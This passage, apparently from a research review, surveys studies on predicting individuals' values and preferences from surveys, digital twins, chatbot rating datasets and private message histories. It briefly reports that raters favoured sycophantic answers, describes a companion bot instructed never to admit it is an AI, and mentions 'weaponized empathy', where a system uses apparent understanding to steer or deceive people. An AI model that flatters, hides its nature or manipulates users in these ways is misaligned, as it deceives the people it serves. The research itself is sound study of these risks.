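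If the records are the main problem, more questions of the same sort may not help. A woman's scores for anxiety, vocabulary and financial knowledge are weak evidence of whether she would share a particular article, and probably even weaker evidence of what she would tell her dying father.

### Why the interview study found more individuality

The interview study was more encouraging. When Claude Opus 5.5 received interviews and survey answers, its predictions matched the participant more often than they matched generic answers, and 3.6 percentage points more often than they matched a demographic prediction. Across eight measures of distortion, this information closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between demographic predictions and real answers. Hyper-rationality in the economic games did not improve, and the two groups agree on this point.

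The interviews can't explain the difference, because Park and colleagues got equally accurate predictions from survey answers alone. The model may explain part of it, since Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than anything Peng and colleagues used and made better predictions from the interviews than GPT-4o had. But Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the Twin-2K-500 data, and their best correlation was only 0.23, from the original GPT-4.1 with less randomness in its answers. Park and colleagues looked for the distortions in their own data, so their results don't show how Claude Opus 5.5 would do on the 164 outcomes.

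The two groups also calculate correlations differently. As Peng and colleagues point out, the interview study's main correlations compare one person's answers with the predictions across several questions. This gives higher figures, because a model scores higher for predicting that people in general give more in one game than in another. In the economic games, predictions from interviews and surveys had correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 by this method, but the interview predictions reached only 0.11 when ranking people within each game.

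The most important difference is probably the choice of questions. Park and colleagues predicted answers to the General Social Survey, and their survey-based record contained the person's other answers to the same questionnaire, given on the same day. Peng and colleagues predicted answers that people gave months later, in studies on topics the record barely covered.

German data supports this explanation. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 participants in the Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed German households since 1984. They took 949 questions from the 2023 data, withheld 183 at random and gave the models some or all of the other 766. The best correlation across people was 0.59, three times the figure for Twin-2K-500. One model, Qwen 3, was 5.6 percentage points more accurate with the full record than with background answers alone, compared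 with a difference of 0.2 points in the 19 studies.

Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that the German questions reveal more about individuals. But a random split also leaves many related questions on both sides. Of the 183 withheld questions, about 41 concerned migration and integration, and 30 concerned housing and household equipment. A record showing that someone recently came to Germany as a refugee probably reveals many of their answers to the migration questions. Only seven of the withheld questions were about attitudes, values and personality, so the high overall correlation is weak evidence about values.

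None of these studies varied only how similar the new questions were to the person's record. A study that did would keep the people, model and scoring the same, and ask some questions close to the record and others far from it. Until someone runs one, the 19 studies are a better guide than the interview study to how well an assistant would handle an unfamiliar problem, because users seldom ask about something they have already answered in a questionnaire.

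### Letting the twins answer

If twins were accurate enough, they could relieve the shortage of data. A person would answer questions for two hours, and her twin could answer thousands more. Companies already sell this idea to pollsters and market researchers. Simile, co-founded by several of the interview study's researchers, has raised $100 million, according to Peng and colleagues. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling notes that some companies ask AI what people would think instead of asking people.

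Twins are not yet reliable even for averages, where individual errors could cancel out. In the 19 studies, the twins' average answer differed from the real average by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that a researcher could get a similarly accurate estimate by surveying roughly ten real people.

The errors are also hard to foresee. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns compared a system of simulated respondents with real polls. The system came within 2.1 percentage points on approval of Donald Trump but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Increasing the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Adding respondents reduces random error but doesn't correct errors they all share. The study comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of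 real people and so has an interest in the result, but its findings agree with those of the 19 studies.

Park and colleagues cite a September 2026 report from Pew, which conducts large surveys of Americans, titled *Can AI stand in for human survey-takers? Not really*. Gallup, another polling organisation, sees a more limited use for simulated answers, such as testing draft questions before putting them to people. It promises never to present simulated answers as human responses. Testing drafts this way seems sensible, because a bad simulation does little harm when real respondents still provide the data.

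Existing household panels are a better way to ease the shortage because their records come from real people. More than 28,000 people took part in the German panel in 2023, and 16,055 of them had records complete enough for Kinzinger and Hartmann to use. The panel also surveys the same people over many years, unlike the World Values Survey and Twin-2K-500. Kinzinger and Hartmann used only one year of data, so they did not test whether older answers help predict later ones.

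Panels also have gaps. Only 61 of the 949 questions concern attitudes, values and personality, and access is harder than for Twin-2K-500. Researchers need a contract, and the licence ruled out closed commercial models, so Kinzinger and Hartmann ran three freely available ones on their own hardware.

They also found that the model's predictions were up to 9.8 percentage points more accurate when it was given full lists of questions and answers instead of summaries. A summary can keep the direction of a value but lose its strength. For example, one summary reduced the answer "does not apply at all", the lowest of several options on a question about getting annoyed, to a statement that the woman does not get annoyed.

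### Real answers to check the simulated ones

Simulated records can't remove the need for real ones, because researchers have to ask the person to find out whether her twin is right. Once she has answered, they no longer need the twin's answer to that question. They can save effort by checking only a sample of answers, but this works only if the twin's errors on other questions are similar. The polls and the default effect suggest that they often are not. Experts can't easily spot the errors either. Peng and colleagues asked 68 experts, mostly academics and managers, to predict the results of five experiments for people and for twins. The actual effects fell within the margin of error of the experts' predictions in all five experiments for people, but in only two for twins.

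Training on simulated respondents raises the same difficulty. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a model trained on a large collection of questionnaires, personal writing and experiments. The paper reports an average accuracy of 0.504 in predicting individuals' withheld answers, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general models. Much of the training data came from real people, but for experiments whose individual answers were not public, the researchers invented respondents whose answers reproduced the published averages, spreads and effects.

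A model can learn from invented respondents how answers are distributed in a group. But published averages don't show which answers came from the same person. Suppose half of 100 people say that doctors should always tell patients the truth, and half say that children should always tell their parents the truth. The same 50 people may have agreed with both statements, or each person may have agreed with only one. Both cases give the same averages and spreads but describe very different people, and only individual records can show which one is true.

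If researchers trained a second model on a twin's unchecked answers and then tested it on more of them, a high score would show only that the second model's answers match the twin's. Asking the woman's twin a thousand more questions about honesty would not reveal what she told her father on the phone.

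## Ratings given during live conversations with AI models

People also reveal preferences when they pick the best of two or more chatbot answers, as raters do in reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that HH-RLHF, a well-known dataset Anthropic released in 2022, contains 169,352 such comparisons from 115 raters, or nearly 1,500 per rater on average. However, the dataset doesn't show which comparisons came from the same person. If it did, it would be an unusually deep record of those 115 people's preferences.

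Standard training has no use for that information. It looks for the response scores that best fit the raters' picks under a formula such as

probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If the scores are equal, the probability that the rater chooses A is 50%, and if A's score is one point higher, it is 73%. The formula doesn't include who the rater was or why she chose A. Raters also take much longer to explain a choice than to click on one. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) lists missing rater codes, missing explanations and narrow groups of raters among the main gaps in such data.

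### PRISM: a survey linked to six conversations

To fill these gaps, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific in late 2023. In Britain and the United States, they recruited samples of about 300 people each, matched to the census by age, sex and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate national studies, so that the countries with the most users on Prolific would not dominate. Participants were born in 75 countries, but white, Western and educated people were still overrepresented. The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour.

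Participants first completed a survey. They described their values or guiding principles in their own words, such as what they would want to teach their children. They often mentioned honesty, hard work and empathy. They also wrote instructions for an ideal AI model and rated how important it was for a model to be factual, creative, safe and so on.

Participants then held six conversations with AI models: two about anything they liked, two about something that mattered to them or represented their values, and two about something controversial in their community. They chose the topics and wrote the prompts. Up to four models answered the first prompt, and participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two responses at each later turn. Afterwards, participants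 rated possible reasons for their first choice and described what an ideal conversation would have been like. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored responses, all linked to the participant's code and survey.

Participants chose their own topics, which makes these conversations more like ordinary use but makes participants harder to compare. If one woman prefers a cautious answer about abortion and another prefers a frank answer about her career, the difference may come from the topics. To check this, Kirk and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical prompts. In one group, seven religious and seven non-religious people all asked whether God exists. People's ratings still differed when they had asked the same thing.

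The 21 models are from 2023, so their ranking is out of date, but one result is still relevant to individual records. When the American sample's favourite model appeared beside three others chosen at random, participants rated it highest only 45% of the time.

### Stated preferences and actual ratings

PRISM can be used to compare what people say they want from a model in general with what they respond to in a particular conversation. For example, participants rated how important safety was to them in a survey, and later rated how much it had influenced their choice of response. The two sets of ratings were weakly correlated.

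Kirk and colleagues offer several explanations. People may find it hard to state their preferences in the abstract, or they may say what they think the researchers want to hear. Someone who cares about safety may have talked about recipes, where safety hardly matters, or received four equally unsafe responses. The survey answers probably contributed too, because participants on average rated the importance of accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values (mean 54, standard deviation 26).

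The weak correlations resemble the earlier findings on attitudes and behavior, in which general questions predicted particular acts poorly. But the correlations concern what people want from software, not how much they value honesty or family. To find out whether people who value honesty rate frank responses higher, researchers would have to compare participants' descriptions of their values with the responses they preferred.

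### When the responses are too similar

A user's choice between responses can reveal a value only if the responses differ on it. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user tells a chatbot that she is struggling with a loss. If she is religious, she might want an answer that mentions her faith, and if she is secular, she might prefer to hear that healing takes time. If all the responses are secular, she has to pick a secular one either way.

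A small calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a user is equally likely to be religious or secular, and that religious users choose a spiritual answer over a secular one 80% of the time and secular users 20% of the time. If she chooses the spiritual answer, the probability that she is religious rises from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

Now suppose both answers are secular and differ slightly in tone, so that religious users choose the first 55% of the time and secular users 45%. If she chooses the first, the probability that she is religious rises only to 55%. She would have to make seven such choices in a row to raise it to 80%.

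Most of the comparisons in PRISM are of this weaker kind. Participants rated 27,172 sets of responses, but only the 8,011 sets at the start of a conversation came from different models. The other 70% each contained two responses from the same model, which were more alike in style and content and received closer scores.

Even different models give similar answers. Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among responses to everyday prompts. The researchers had selected some of these responses to express opposing values from two broad contrasts in the World Values Survey: tradition against secular reasoning, and economic and physical security against self-expression. People's choices varied widely in every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language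 models, whose English answers nearly all leaned towards secular reasoning and self-expression. The models' range of answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

When a model generated four responses independently, on average only 15% of the sets included one that leaned towards tradition, and 30% included one that leaned towards security. (These figures are approximate, because GPT-4o classified the responses and was right 80% to 91% of the time in a check.) When Zhang and colleagues had one model write all four responses together and told it to represent diverse values, the figures rose to 60% for tradition and 53% for security.

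They also tested whether more varied responses help a model learn. They replaced the PRISM raters with a program that had one fixed preference, such as always favouring the more traditional response. Models trained on its choices among PRISM's original responses were hardly better than the untrained model at producing responses the program preferred. When the program chose among the more varied responses, the trained models won about 70% to 90% of the comparisons. The program's preference was equally consistent both times, so the original responses must have been the problem. Real raters are less consistent and care about more than one value at a time.

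Zhang and colleagues used the new method to collect a dataset of their own, Community Alignment. Their comparison with the older datasets shows how much more it contains on each person:

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Linked to individual raters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
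| Median conversations per rater | Unknown | 6 | 26 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Written reasons | None | After each conversation | For 44% of comparisons |

The raters came from the same five countries as the survey participants but were a separate group. The researchers hired them through a data-labelling company and paid them $28 to $90 an hour. The raters wrote some of the prompts themselves, and the others were set for them. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people chose among the same responses, so researchers can compare their choices.

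The written reasons may be the most useful part for learning about values. One rater preferred a response about a child because it gave measured advice and recognised that children develop at their own pace. We learn more about her view of parenting from this reason than from her click. However, the responses vary only in some ways. A set may include religious and secular answers that all recommend telling a dying father the truth, in which case we can't learn from the ratings whether the rater would soften the news.

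### Rating scales and disagreement

The rating format also affects what a model learns. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate how a model without safety filtering responded to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses on toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities, using a five-point scale. People who rated the same response disagreed about 85% of the time. Raters also found about a fifth of the responses they considered emotionally aware to be toxic, which a single overall choice would have concealed.

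The researchers then trained seven models on different versions of the toxicity ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score how toxic the models' new responses were.

| Version of the ratings | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Five-point scale, every rating kept | −0.242 |
| Three-point scale, every rating kept | −0.225 |
| Two-point scale, neutral ratings dropped | −0.198 |
| Average of the ratings for each response | −0.229 |
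| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the strictest method, because requiring agreement removes about 85% of the responses, and a model learns less from less data. But averaging also reduces the data, to one rating per response, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating. Majority voting did much worse, perhaps because it ignores how far the minority's ratings were from the winning one.

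The study doesn't show which scale people use most accurately, because the researchers made the shorter scales by merging the original answers instead of asking people again. It also measured the toxicity of a shared model, not how well a model fits an individual. Its main lesson for individual records is to store every original rating with the rater's code, since researchers can calculate a majority vote later.

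Finer scales also have drawbacks. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their slider takes more thought than a simple choice, adds noise, and produces scores that are hard to compare between people. Many scores in PRISM were exactly 1, 50 or 100, so some participants were using the slider as a three-point scale.

### What a person's own ratings add

*PRISM-X*, a follow-up study by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), tested models trained on the earlier PRISM ratings. In September 2025, 530 of the PRISM participants each talked to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. One was the ordinary model. A second had additional training on all the PRISM ratings together, and a third was also adapted to the participant's own ratings. The fourth had no such training but received a written description of the participant.

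To adapt the third version, the researchers gave each participant a numerical code, which the model received along with the prompt and which training adjusted to fit that person's ratings. Training minimised

α × error with the person's own code + (1 − α) × error with a shared code

where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the individual gets. The shared code lets the model serve people it has no ratings from.

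Participants chose the individually adapted version's first response in 31.8% of trials, the pooled version's in 28.5%, the ordinary model's in 22.0% and the described version's in 17.7%. After whole conversations, they rated the individually adapted version only 1.46 points out of 100 higher than the pooled one. The pooled version was 4.33 points ahead of the ordinary model, so about three quarters of the benefit came from training on the whole group's ratings. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people share many preferences, and that the pooled version may already have learned what people who ask certain questions tend to like. There was also little data on each person, with a median of 19 comparisons, most between similar responses. The poor result for written descriptions may not apply to current assistants, because the study used small models that gave shorter answers when they had a description.

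Participants preferred longer answers. Each additional 100 characters in a first response multiplied the odds that they would choose it by 1.57. They also gave higher ratings to sycophantic responses, those that flattered them or agreed too readily. Among responses of equal length, each additional point on a ten-point sycophancy scale was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher. Yet some PRISM participants had written in 2023 that they wanted a model to challenge their views. Someone can sincerely want to be challenged and still enjoy being told she is right, but training a model on her ratings would teach it only to tell her she is right.

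The participants' judgments were not very consistent either. The model a participant rated highest was also the one she ranked first in only 68.8% of trials, although she did both within minutes. Participants' behaviour was a poor guide to their preferences. The model they wrote to first, or wrote to most, matched their stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Preferences may therefore be hard to infer from private conversations that nobody has rated.

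Their general wishes appeared more stable. When participants were shown the instructions they had written in 2023 for an ideal model, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. This is an easier test than writing new instructions from memory, and nearly half made changes when given the chance.

### The shorter of two answers

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to look after her mother, who can no longer live alone, and picks the first of the two answers it gives. That answer suggests that her mother move in with her and that she ask her brother to share the work. The second, which is 200 characters longer, also covers paid carers and care homes and reminds her to look after herself.

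If length had the same effect here as in the follow-up study, and the answers were otherwise equally good, about 71% of people would pick the longer one (1.57² ÷ (1 + 1.57²)). Her choice is therefore a little unusual, and it is tempting to conclude that she puts family duty above her own freedom. There are many other possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Type | What would help to confirm or rule it out |
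|---|---|---|
| She believes children should care for their parents themselves | Value | Offer two answers of equal length, one recommending that her mother move in and one recommending a care home |
| She wants to respect her mother's wish to live with family | Value | Ask what she would choose if her mother preferred a care home |
| She likes short answers | Taste | Offer the same advice in two lengths, then do the same for a question about cooking |
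| She dislikes being told to look after herself | Taste | Offer the longer answer again without that sentence |
| She can't afford paid care | Circumstance | Ask what she would choose if it were free |
| She has already visited care homes and ruled them out | Circumstance | Ask what she has tried so far |
| She was reading on her phone in a hospital corridor | Circumstance | Repeat the choice when she has more time |
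| She picked the answer because of its place on the screen | Chance | Swap the two answers and repeat the choice |

The last explanation is plausible. In the follow-up study, participants gave the top rank to the model in the last of four positions in 28.6% of trials, although the order was random.

A good first step would be to offer her two answers of equal length, which rules out the most obvious explanation other than a value. If she again prefers the answer in which her mother moves in, a taste for brevity can't explain her choice, but money and her mother's wishes still can. If she makes the same choice when professional care is free and her mother has no preference, family duty becomes a much more likely explanation. Some researchers try to automate this process by using earlier answers to choose the most informative next question.

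Asking her why she chose the first answer would be quicker and could settle several of these points at once, along with others the researcher hadn't thought of. But her explanation would be a self-report, and she may find it easier to mention her duty to her mother than her lack of money. None of these observations would show whether she takes her mother in.

### Five days of personalised advice

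Ratings of single conversations also can't show what happens when people return to an assistant that knows them. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers set the topics, such as personal boundaries or a difficult conversation the participant needed to have.

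Participants were randomly assigned to three groups. In the first, the model had no personal information. In the second, it received summaries of the participant's earlier conversations. In the third, it received a summary of a long survey on the participant's personality, work, politics and life events. The survey included a short version of Schwartz's value questionnaire and questions about moral principles.

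In all three groups, participants felt closer to the model over time and found it more competent and useful. Personalisation made no clear difference to any of this, or to how appropriate they found its responses, even though they noticed that the model was tailoring its answers. This weakens the case for using a value questionnaire to improve an assistant's advice, but it is not a direct test, because the value scores were a small part of a long survey and no group received them alone.

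After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing to follow the model's advice than the group without personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model can feel intrusive if it seems to know too much too soon. But the second group's model had no earlier conversations to draw on that day, only instructions to personalise, and those instructions may have made its answers worse. Willingness to follow advice rose in every group during the week, and rose fastest in the group with the survey summaries.

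The number of personal details in participants' messages rose from day to day in every group, and rose faster in the group whose model remembered earlier conversations. Participants in that group didn't describe their conversations as more intimate than the others did, so they may not have noticed how much they were sharing. The researchers had not registered this analysis in advance, and the effect was small. After five days, people in the first two groups felt less comfortable asking other people for advice, while those in the survey group did not.

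An assistant that remembers its users may therefore collect richer records than a survey, partly because it encourages users to disclose more. Akbulut and colleagues caution that people who choose their own topics might behave differently from paid participants with a daily assignment.

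## Values inferred from chat logs and private messages

When people talk to an assistant or text their families, they leave a record of their situations, their reasons and some of their conduct, without filling in a questionnaire. A message telling a sick father that his scan looked good, for example, is itself an act. Inferring what a person values from thousands of ordinary messages is hard. Researchers have begun to use language models for this and to compare the results with what the writers say about themselves.

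### A month with a chatbot called Day

Yun and colleagues had 20 people in their twenties chat with Day, a companion bot built on Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers instructed Day to behave like a good friend, with a body and opinions of its own, and never to identify itself as an AI. Participants had to complete eight sessions of at least five minutes each, but on average they spent 3.3 hours and sent 159 messages over about three and a half weeks. They talked about rodeos, video games, exam pressure and burnout.

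Day's basic instructions did not mention values, because the researchers wanted values to come up in ordinary conversation. But before each session, Gemini 2.5 Pro read the earlier messages and wrote a strategy for Day, and one version of Gemini's instructions told it to look for the person's "core motivations, fears, values".

Participants also completed Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire. In a long interview afterwards, they judged what models had inferred from their chats. One exercise tested whether a model could answer five questions in their place: one about wealth, one about community and individual freedom, and three that the participant would ask a possible new friend, such as "What does love mean to you?" Participants read four answers to each question and rated how much each answer sounded like them, without knowing where the answers came from.

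Participants rated the answers from 0 ("not like me at all") to 100 ("very much like me"). Answers based on the chats received 77, those based on the questionnaire scores 73, those based on random value scores 51, and those meant to be the participant's opposite 35. A month of conversation was only slightly more useful than the 19 questionnaire scores. Even that small lead may come from style, because the model could copy a participant's way of writing from the chats but not from the scores. The 51 for random answers is a reason for caution about such ratings in general, since some participants gave these answers middling marks because they were pleasant and vague enough to fit almost anyone.

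### Guessing 57 answers from the chats

In a stricter test, Gemini 2.5 Pro read each participant's chats and filled in the questionnaire for them. Its answer on the 1-to-6 scale matched the participant's 30.1% of the time and was within one point 63.6% of the time. Two people picking numbers at random would match 17% of the time and be within one point 44% of the time. Real answers are easier to guess than random ones because most people use the upper half of the scale, and a program that always answered 5 would be within one point of every answer in that half.

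Yun and colleagues also report weighted kappa, a measure that corrects for this:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared error after shuffling the model's answers)

It is 1 if the model matches every answer and 0 if it does no better than its own shuffled answers.

| Value | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79.4% | 0.41 |
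| Benevolence-dependability | 79.4% | 0.24 |
| Tradition | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Self-direction in thought | 74.6% | 0.01 |

For self-direction in thought, the model was usually close but did no better than chance at telling participants apart, probably because nearly everyone considered it important to form their own opinions. Across all 19 values, kappa averages about 0.25. With so few participants, the figures for single values are very uncertain. (The percentages fit 63 answers per value, which would be 21 people instead of 20.)

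The correlation between the model's value scores and the participants' own was about 0.58. Part of this correlation probably reflects priorities that most people share, such as caring more about being a reliable friend than about owning expensive things.

The model overstated self-direction and understated tradition and power. Yun and colleagues suspect that it had absorbed a leaning towards openness to change from its training data. Another possible reason is that it had to give every description a number, even if the subject had never come up. Only 6% of the topics in the chats fell under the heading of culture. Some of the disagreements show how little the model sometimes had to go on:

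| Description | Participant's rating | Model's rating | What the model relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is important that his country is secure and stable | 5 | 2 | He had never mentioned it |
| It is important to him to be wealthy | 5 | 2 | Among other things, a cheap kebab he had for lunch |
| It is important to him to care for nature | 6 | 2 | It saw no connection with his talk of meditation |
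| It is important that no one should ever shame her | 3 | 6 | She had said that she felt embarrassed to exist |
| It is important to have the power to make people do what he wants | 2 | 5 | He had enjoyed provoking reactions from the chatbot |

Some mismatches come from errors in the questionnaire answers rather than from the model. One participant realised she had misread some of the questions. Another, who is Korean, thought Koreans tend to pick the middle of a scale. A third hesitated over the item about a "secure and stable" country because she worried that agreeing would make her sound like a Republican. For self-direction in thought, participants' answers to the three descriptions were barely consistent with each other (Cronbach's alpha was 0.18), so knowing someone's general attitude would have helped little in predicting any one answer.

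Sometimes both ratings may be right, when the questionnaire records a person's concern and the chats reflect what they do about it. One woman gave caring for nature a 5 on her questionnaire, and the model gave it a 2 based on her chats. She thought the 2 was fair, because she cares about nature but does little to protect it.

### Thirteen convinced participants

At the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI systems can understand human values. They were judging AI in general, not the model's account of themselves. When they had to choose between two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 preferred the one from their own questionnaire to the model's. At least eight of the 13 must therefore have found the questionnaire more accurate. (This doesn't prove that it was, because people may have recognised the pattern of their own answers.)

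The model's explanations probably helped convince people. For each of the 57 ratings, participants could read a first-person justification, often in their own style. The man who had rated his country's security at 5 read that he never thinks about it, and he agreed: "this one is really true. I just don't think about it." The model had no evidence about his view, but he began to doubt his own answer. Yun and colleagues describe this as automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's judgment.

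Other participants changed their minds for better reasons, for example because they realized from an explanation that they had misunderstood a question. Both groups ended up agreeing with the model, so we can't tell from agreement after an explanation whether the model was right or merely persuasive. Researchers could better separate the two by recording participants' judgments before showing them the reasons, or by comparing the model's inferences with what participants do later. People's conviction that AI understands values is still worth measuring, because it may lead them to accept a wrong description of themselves. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of someone to steer or deceive them.

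### Messages to friends, parents and bosses

*Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) used chat messages that participants had written before they knew about the study, so they could not have tailored the messages to it. Eighteen people, with a median age of 19.5, uploaded 79 chat histories from iMessage, WhatsApp, Discord and Slack. Each history was a conversation with one person or group, such as a friend, a mother or a project team, and spanned at least two months. But the participants chose which chats to upload, and in pilot sessions several people admitted to holding back the most sensitive conversations.

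The software started a new conversation whenever two hours passed without a message, which produced 5,869 conversations. Gemma 3, which the researchers ran on university-controlled servers, then rated how strongly the participant had expressed each of Schwartz's ten original values. The scale ran from 1 (acts against the value) to 5, with a separate "no data" option for values that had not come up. In pilot tests without this option, models gave low ratings to values that nobody had discussed. The model that filled in questionnaires from the chats with Day had no such option, which may partly explain why it understated tradition.

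To combine the ratings for one relationship, the software gives each a weight:

weight = (0.2 + 0.8 × insight ÷ 100) × (confidence ÷ 100)

Here "insight" is the model's estimate of how much the whole conversation reveals about the person, and "confidence" is how clearly the conversation shows a particular value. Suppose the woman reassures her father about his scan, and the model rates her conformity, which includes not upsetting people, at 5, with an insight of 100 and a confidence of 90. In another conversation they arrange a lift to the hospital, and the model rates her conformity at 2, with an insight of 25 and a confidence of 40. The weights are 0.90 and 0.16, so her weighted average for conformity towards her father is 4.5, compared with an unweighted average of 3.5. Conversations with "no data" on conformity don't count.

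Koo and colleagues first tested whether these profiles differ reliably between relationships. They built a profile of each relationship from 70% of its conversations, then had a program match other conversations to the most similar profile. The program picked the correct relationship 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% by chance, and beat chance for 16 of the 18 participants. The profiles therefore contain some information about whom a person is talking to, but the program matched most individual conversations to the wrong relationship.

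The second test compared the differences with the participants' own impressions. Before seeing any results, participants said whether they agreed with statements such as "I show more achievement towards my adviser than towards my friends". Excluding neutral answers, they agreed with the software about the direction of the difference 71.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers asked each participant only about the ten largest differences the software had found, where it should be most accurate, because, they argue, people can't reliably judge small differences in how they come across. That is reasonable, but it leaves the small differences untested.

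The ratings also reproduced Schwartz's circle. Across conversations, neighbouring values were positively correlated (0.26 on average) and opposite values were negatively correlated (−0.17). But this pattern may have come from the model rather than the conversations, because the model was instructed to act as a specialist in Schwartz's theory and rated all ten values in a single response.

### Does a different listener mean a different value?

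Koo and colleagues measure what they call "demonstrated values", the values someone expresses in a particular relationship, and argue that none of a person's profiles is more authentic than the others. They object to treating the differences between relationships as error around a person's true score and averaging them away, which one could do because Schwartz defines values as general.

Their interviews suggest that the answer depends on where the difference comes from. One participant scored high on achievement in a group devoted to completing video games as fast as possible, which mostly reflects the subject of the conversation. Another scored higher on power and lower on benevolence in a student project he led than in one where he was an ordinary member. He attributed this to his role, but how someone behaves when in charge surely also reveals something about his values.

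Some differences arise because the same behaviour means different things to different people. One man and his close friend show affection by teasing each other. When the software showed that his benevolence towards this friend had increased over time, he thought they had become more formal and said the friendship would be better with less benevolence. Another case, unlike this one, was plainly a measurement error, because the model treated a joke between a participant and his mother as literal and gave him a low score for universalism.

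Averaging across messages could hide the principle that explains them. Suppose the woman with the dying father writes to him that the doctors are hopeful and to her brother that the scan was bad. Her average score for honesty would be middling, which describes neither message. From the difference between the two, a reader might infer that she protects people who are frightened and is frank with those who have to make plans. That would be a general principle, as Schwartz's definition requires. An assistant that drafts her messages would need to know this principle more than her average score.

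To find such principles, researchers would have to compare what one person says to different people about the same subject. The matching test doesn't make this comparison, because conversations with a boss and with a friend differ in subject as well as listener. The woman's two messages would allow it, because both are about the same scan.

Old messages can also show how a person's values change. One participant's universalism rose over years of chats with her friends. She connected this with going to college, where she went from considering herself right-leaning to being "more like I'm leftist". To measure the same change with a questionnaire, researchers would have had to survey her both before and after it.

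### What people never type

None of these histories would include the phone call to the dying father. One participant texted his friends but called his own father about anything substantial. Another said he phones people or meets them in person for important conversations. Text messages may most often leave out the matters that reveal most about a person's values. Yun and colleagues asked their participants whether reading a stranger's private messages would let them know that person well. Eight said yes, four said no, and eight said only partly.

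Messages also contain more evidence about some values than others. In the messages that Koo and colleagues collected, the model found evidence about self-direction, stimulation and conformity in more than 94% of conversations, but evidence about tradition in only 18% and about universalism in 21%. People constantly make plans and choices in their messages, whereas a religious person may have little reason to explain her faith to a family that shares it. Longer logs would provide more evidence about values that come up only now and then, such as tradition, but not about subjects that someone avoids in writing.

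Records of everyday computer use, which Park and colleagues propose adding to their interviews, could fill some of these gaps. Koo and colleagues note that people leave traces in what they watch, search for and buy, usually without meaning to document themselves. They cite *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025), by Shaikh and colleagues, as work on learning about people from such traces. These records show what people did without anyone having to remember or describe it. A browser history could show that the woman spent three nights reading about her father's illness, which she might never mention to a chatbot. But it wouldn't show whether she was preparing to tell him the truth or looking for a reason to stay hopeful, because the same searches fit both. Even if the log could be used to predict her next click, that question could remain open.

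### When a model does the labelling

Both studies used a language model to determine what counts as evidence of a value. Some of its mistakes come from missing context. In one of the private chats, friends were joking about *The Exorcist* and some photos that the model could not see, and their language seemed threatening and religious out of context. In another, the model interpreted a participant's effort to finish a task as concern for his group, but he said he "just wanted to get things done".

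Koo and colleagues compared 12 models on 245 of their own conversations rather than having people check the labels. Outsiders would have had to read private conversations, and might also have misread them without knowing the history of the relationship. When two models rated a value in a single conversation, their ratings differed by an average of 0.84 points on the five-point scale. Once the ratings were averaged over a whole chat history, the models largely agreed on which values ranked highest, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Averaging removes much of the random disagreement, but it can't remove biases that the models share, and models that learn from similar texts may well share several.

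Comparing one person's messages across relationships offers some protection against such a bias. If a model rates everyone's self-direction half a point too high, it does so for both the woman's messages to her father and those to her colleagues, so the difference between the two stays the same. Yun and colleagues didn't have this protection because they compared the model's ratings from the chats with Day directly to questionnaire scores. The protection also fails if the bias depends on how people write. Many people use formal language with a boss and slang with friends, or a different language with their parents, and a model may interpret some of these less well than others.

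Neither study compared the labels with how people behaved outside the messages. Yun and colleagues checked them against a questionnaire, and Koo and colleagues checked them against people's impressions of their own relationships. Both are self-reports, and people can be wrong about themselves in the same way in both. The studies show how closely a model's account of a person matches the person's own account, but not which is right when they differ.

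### How talking to a model shifts priorities

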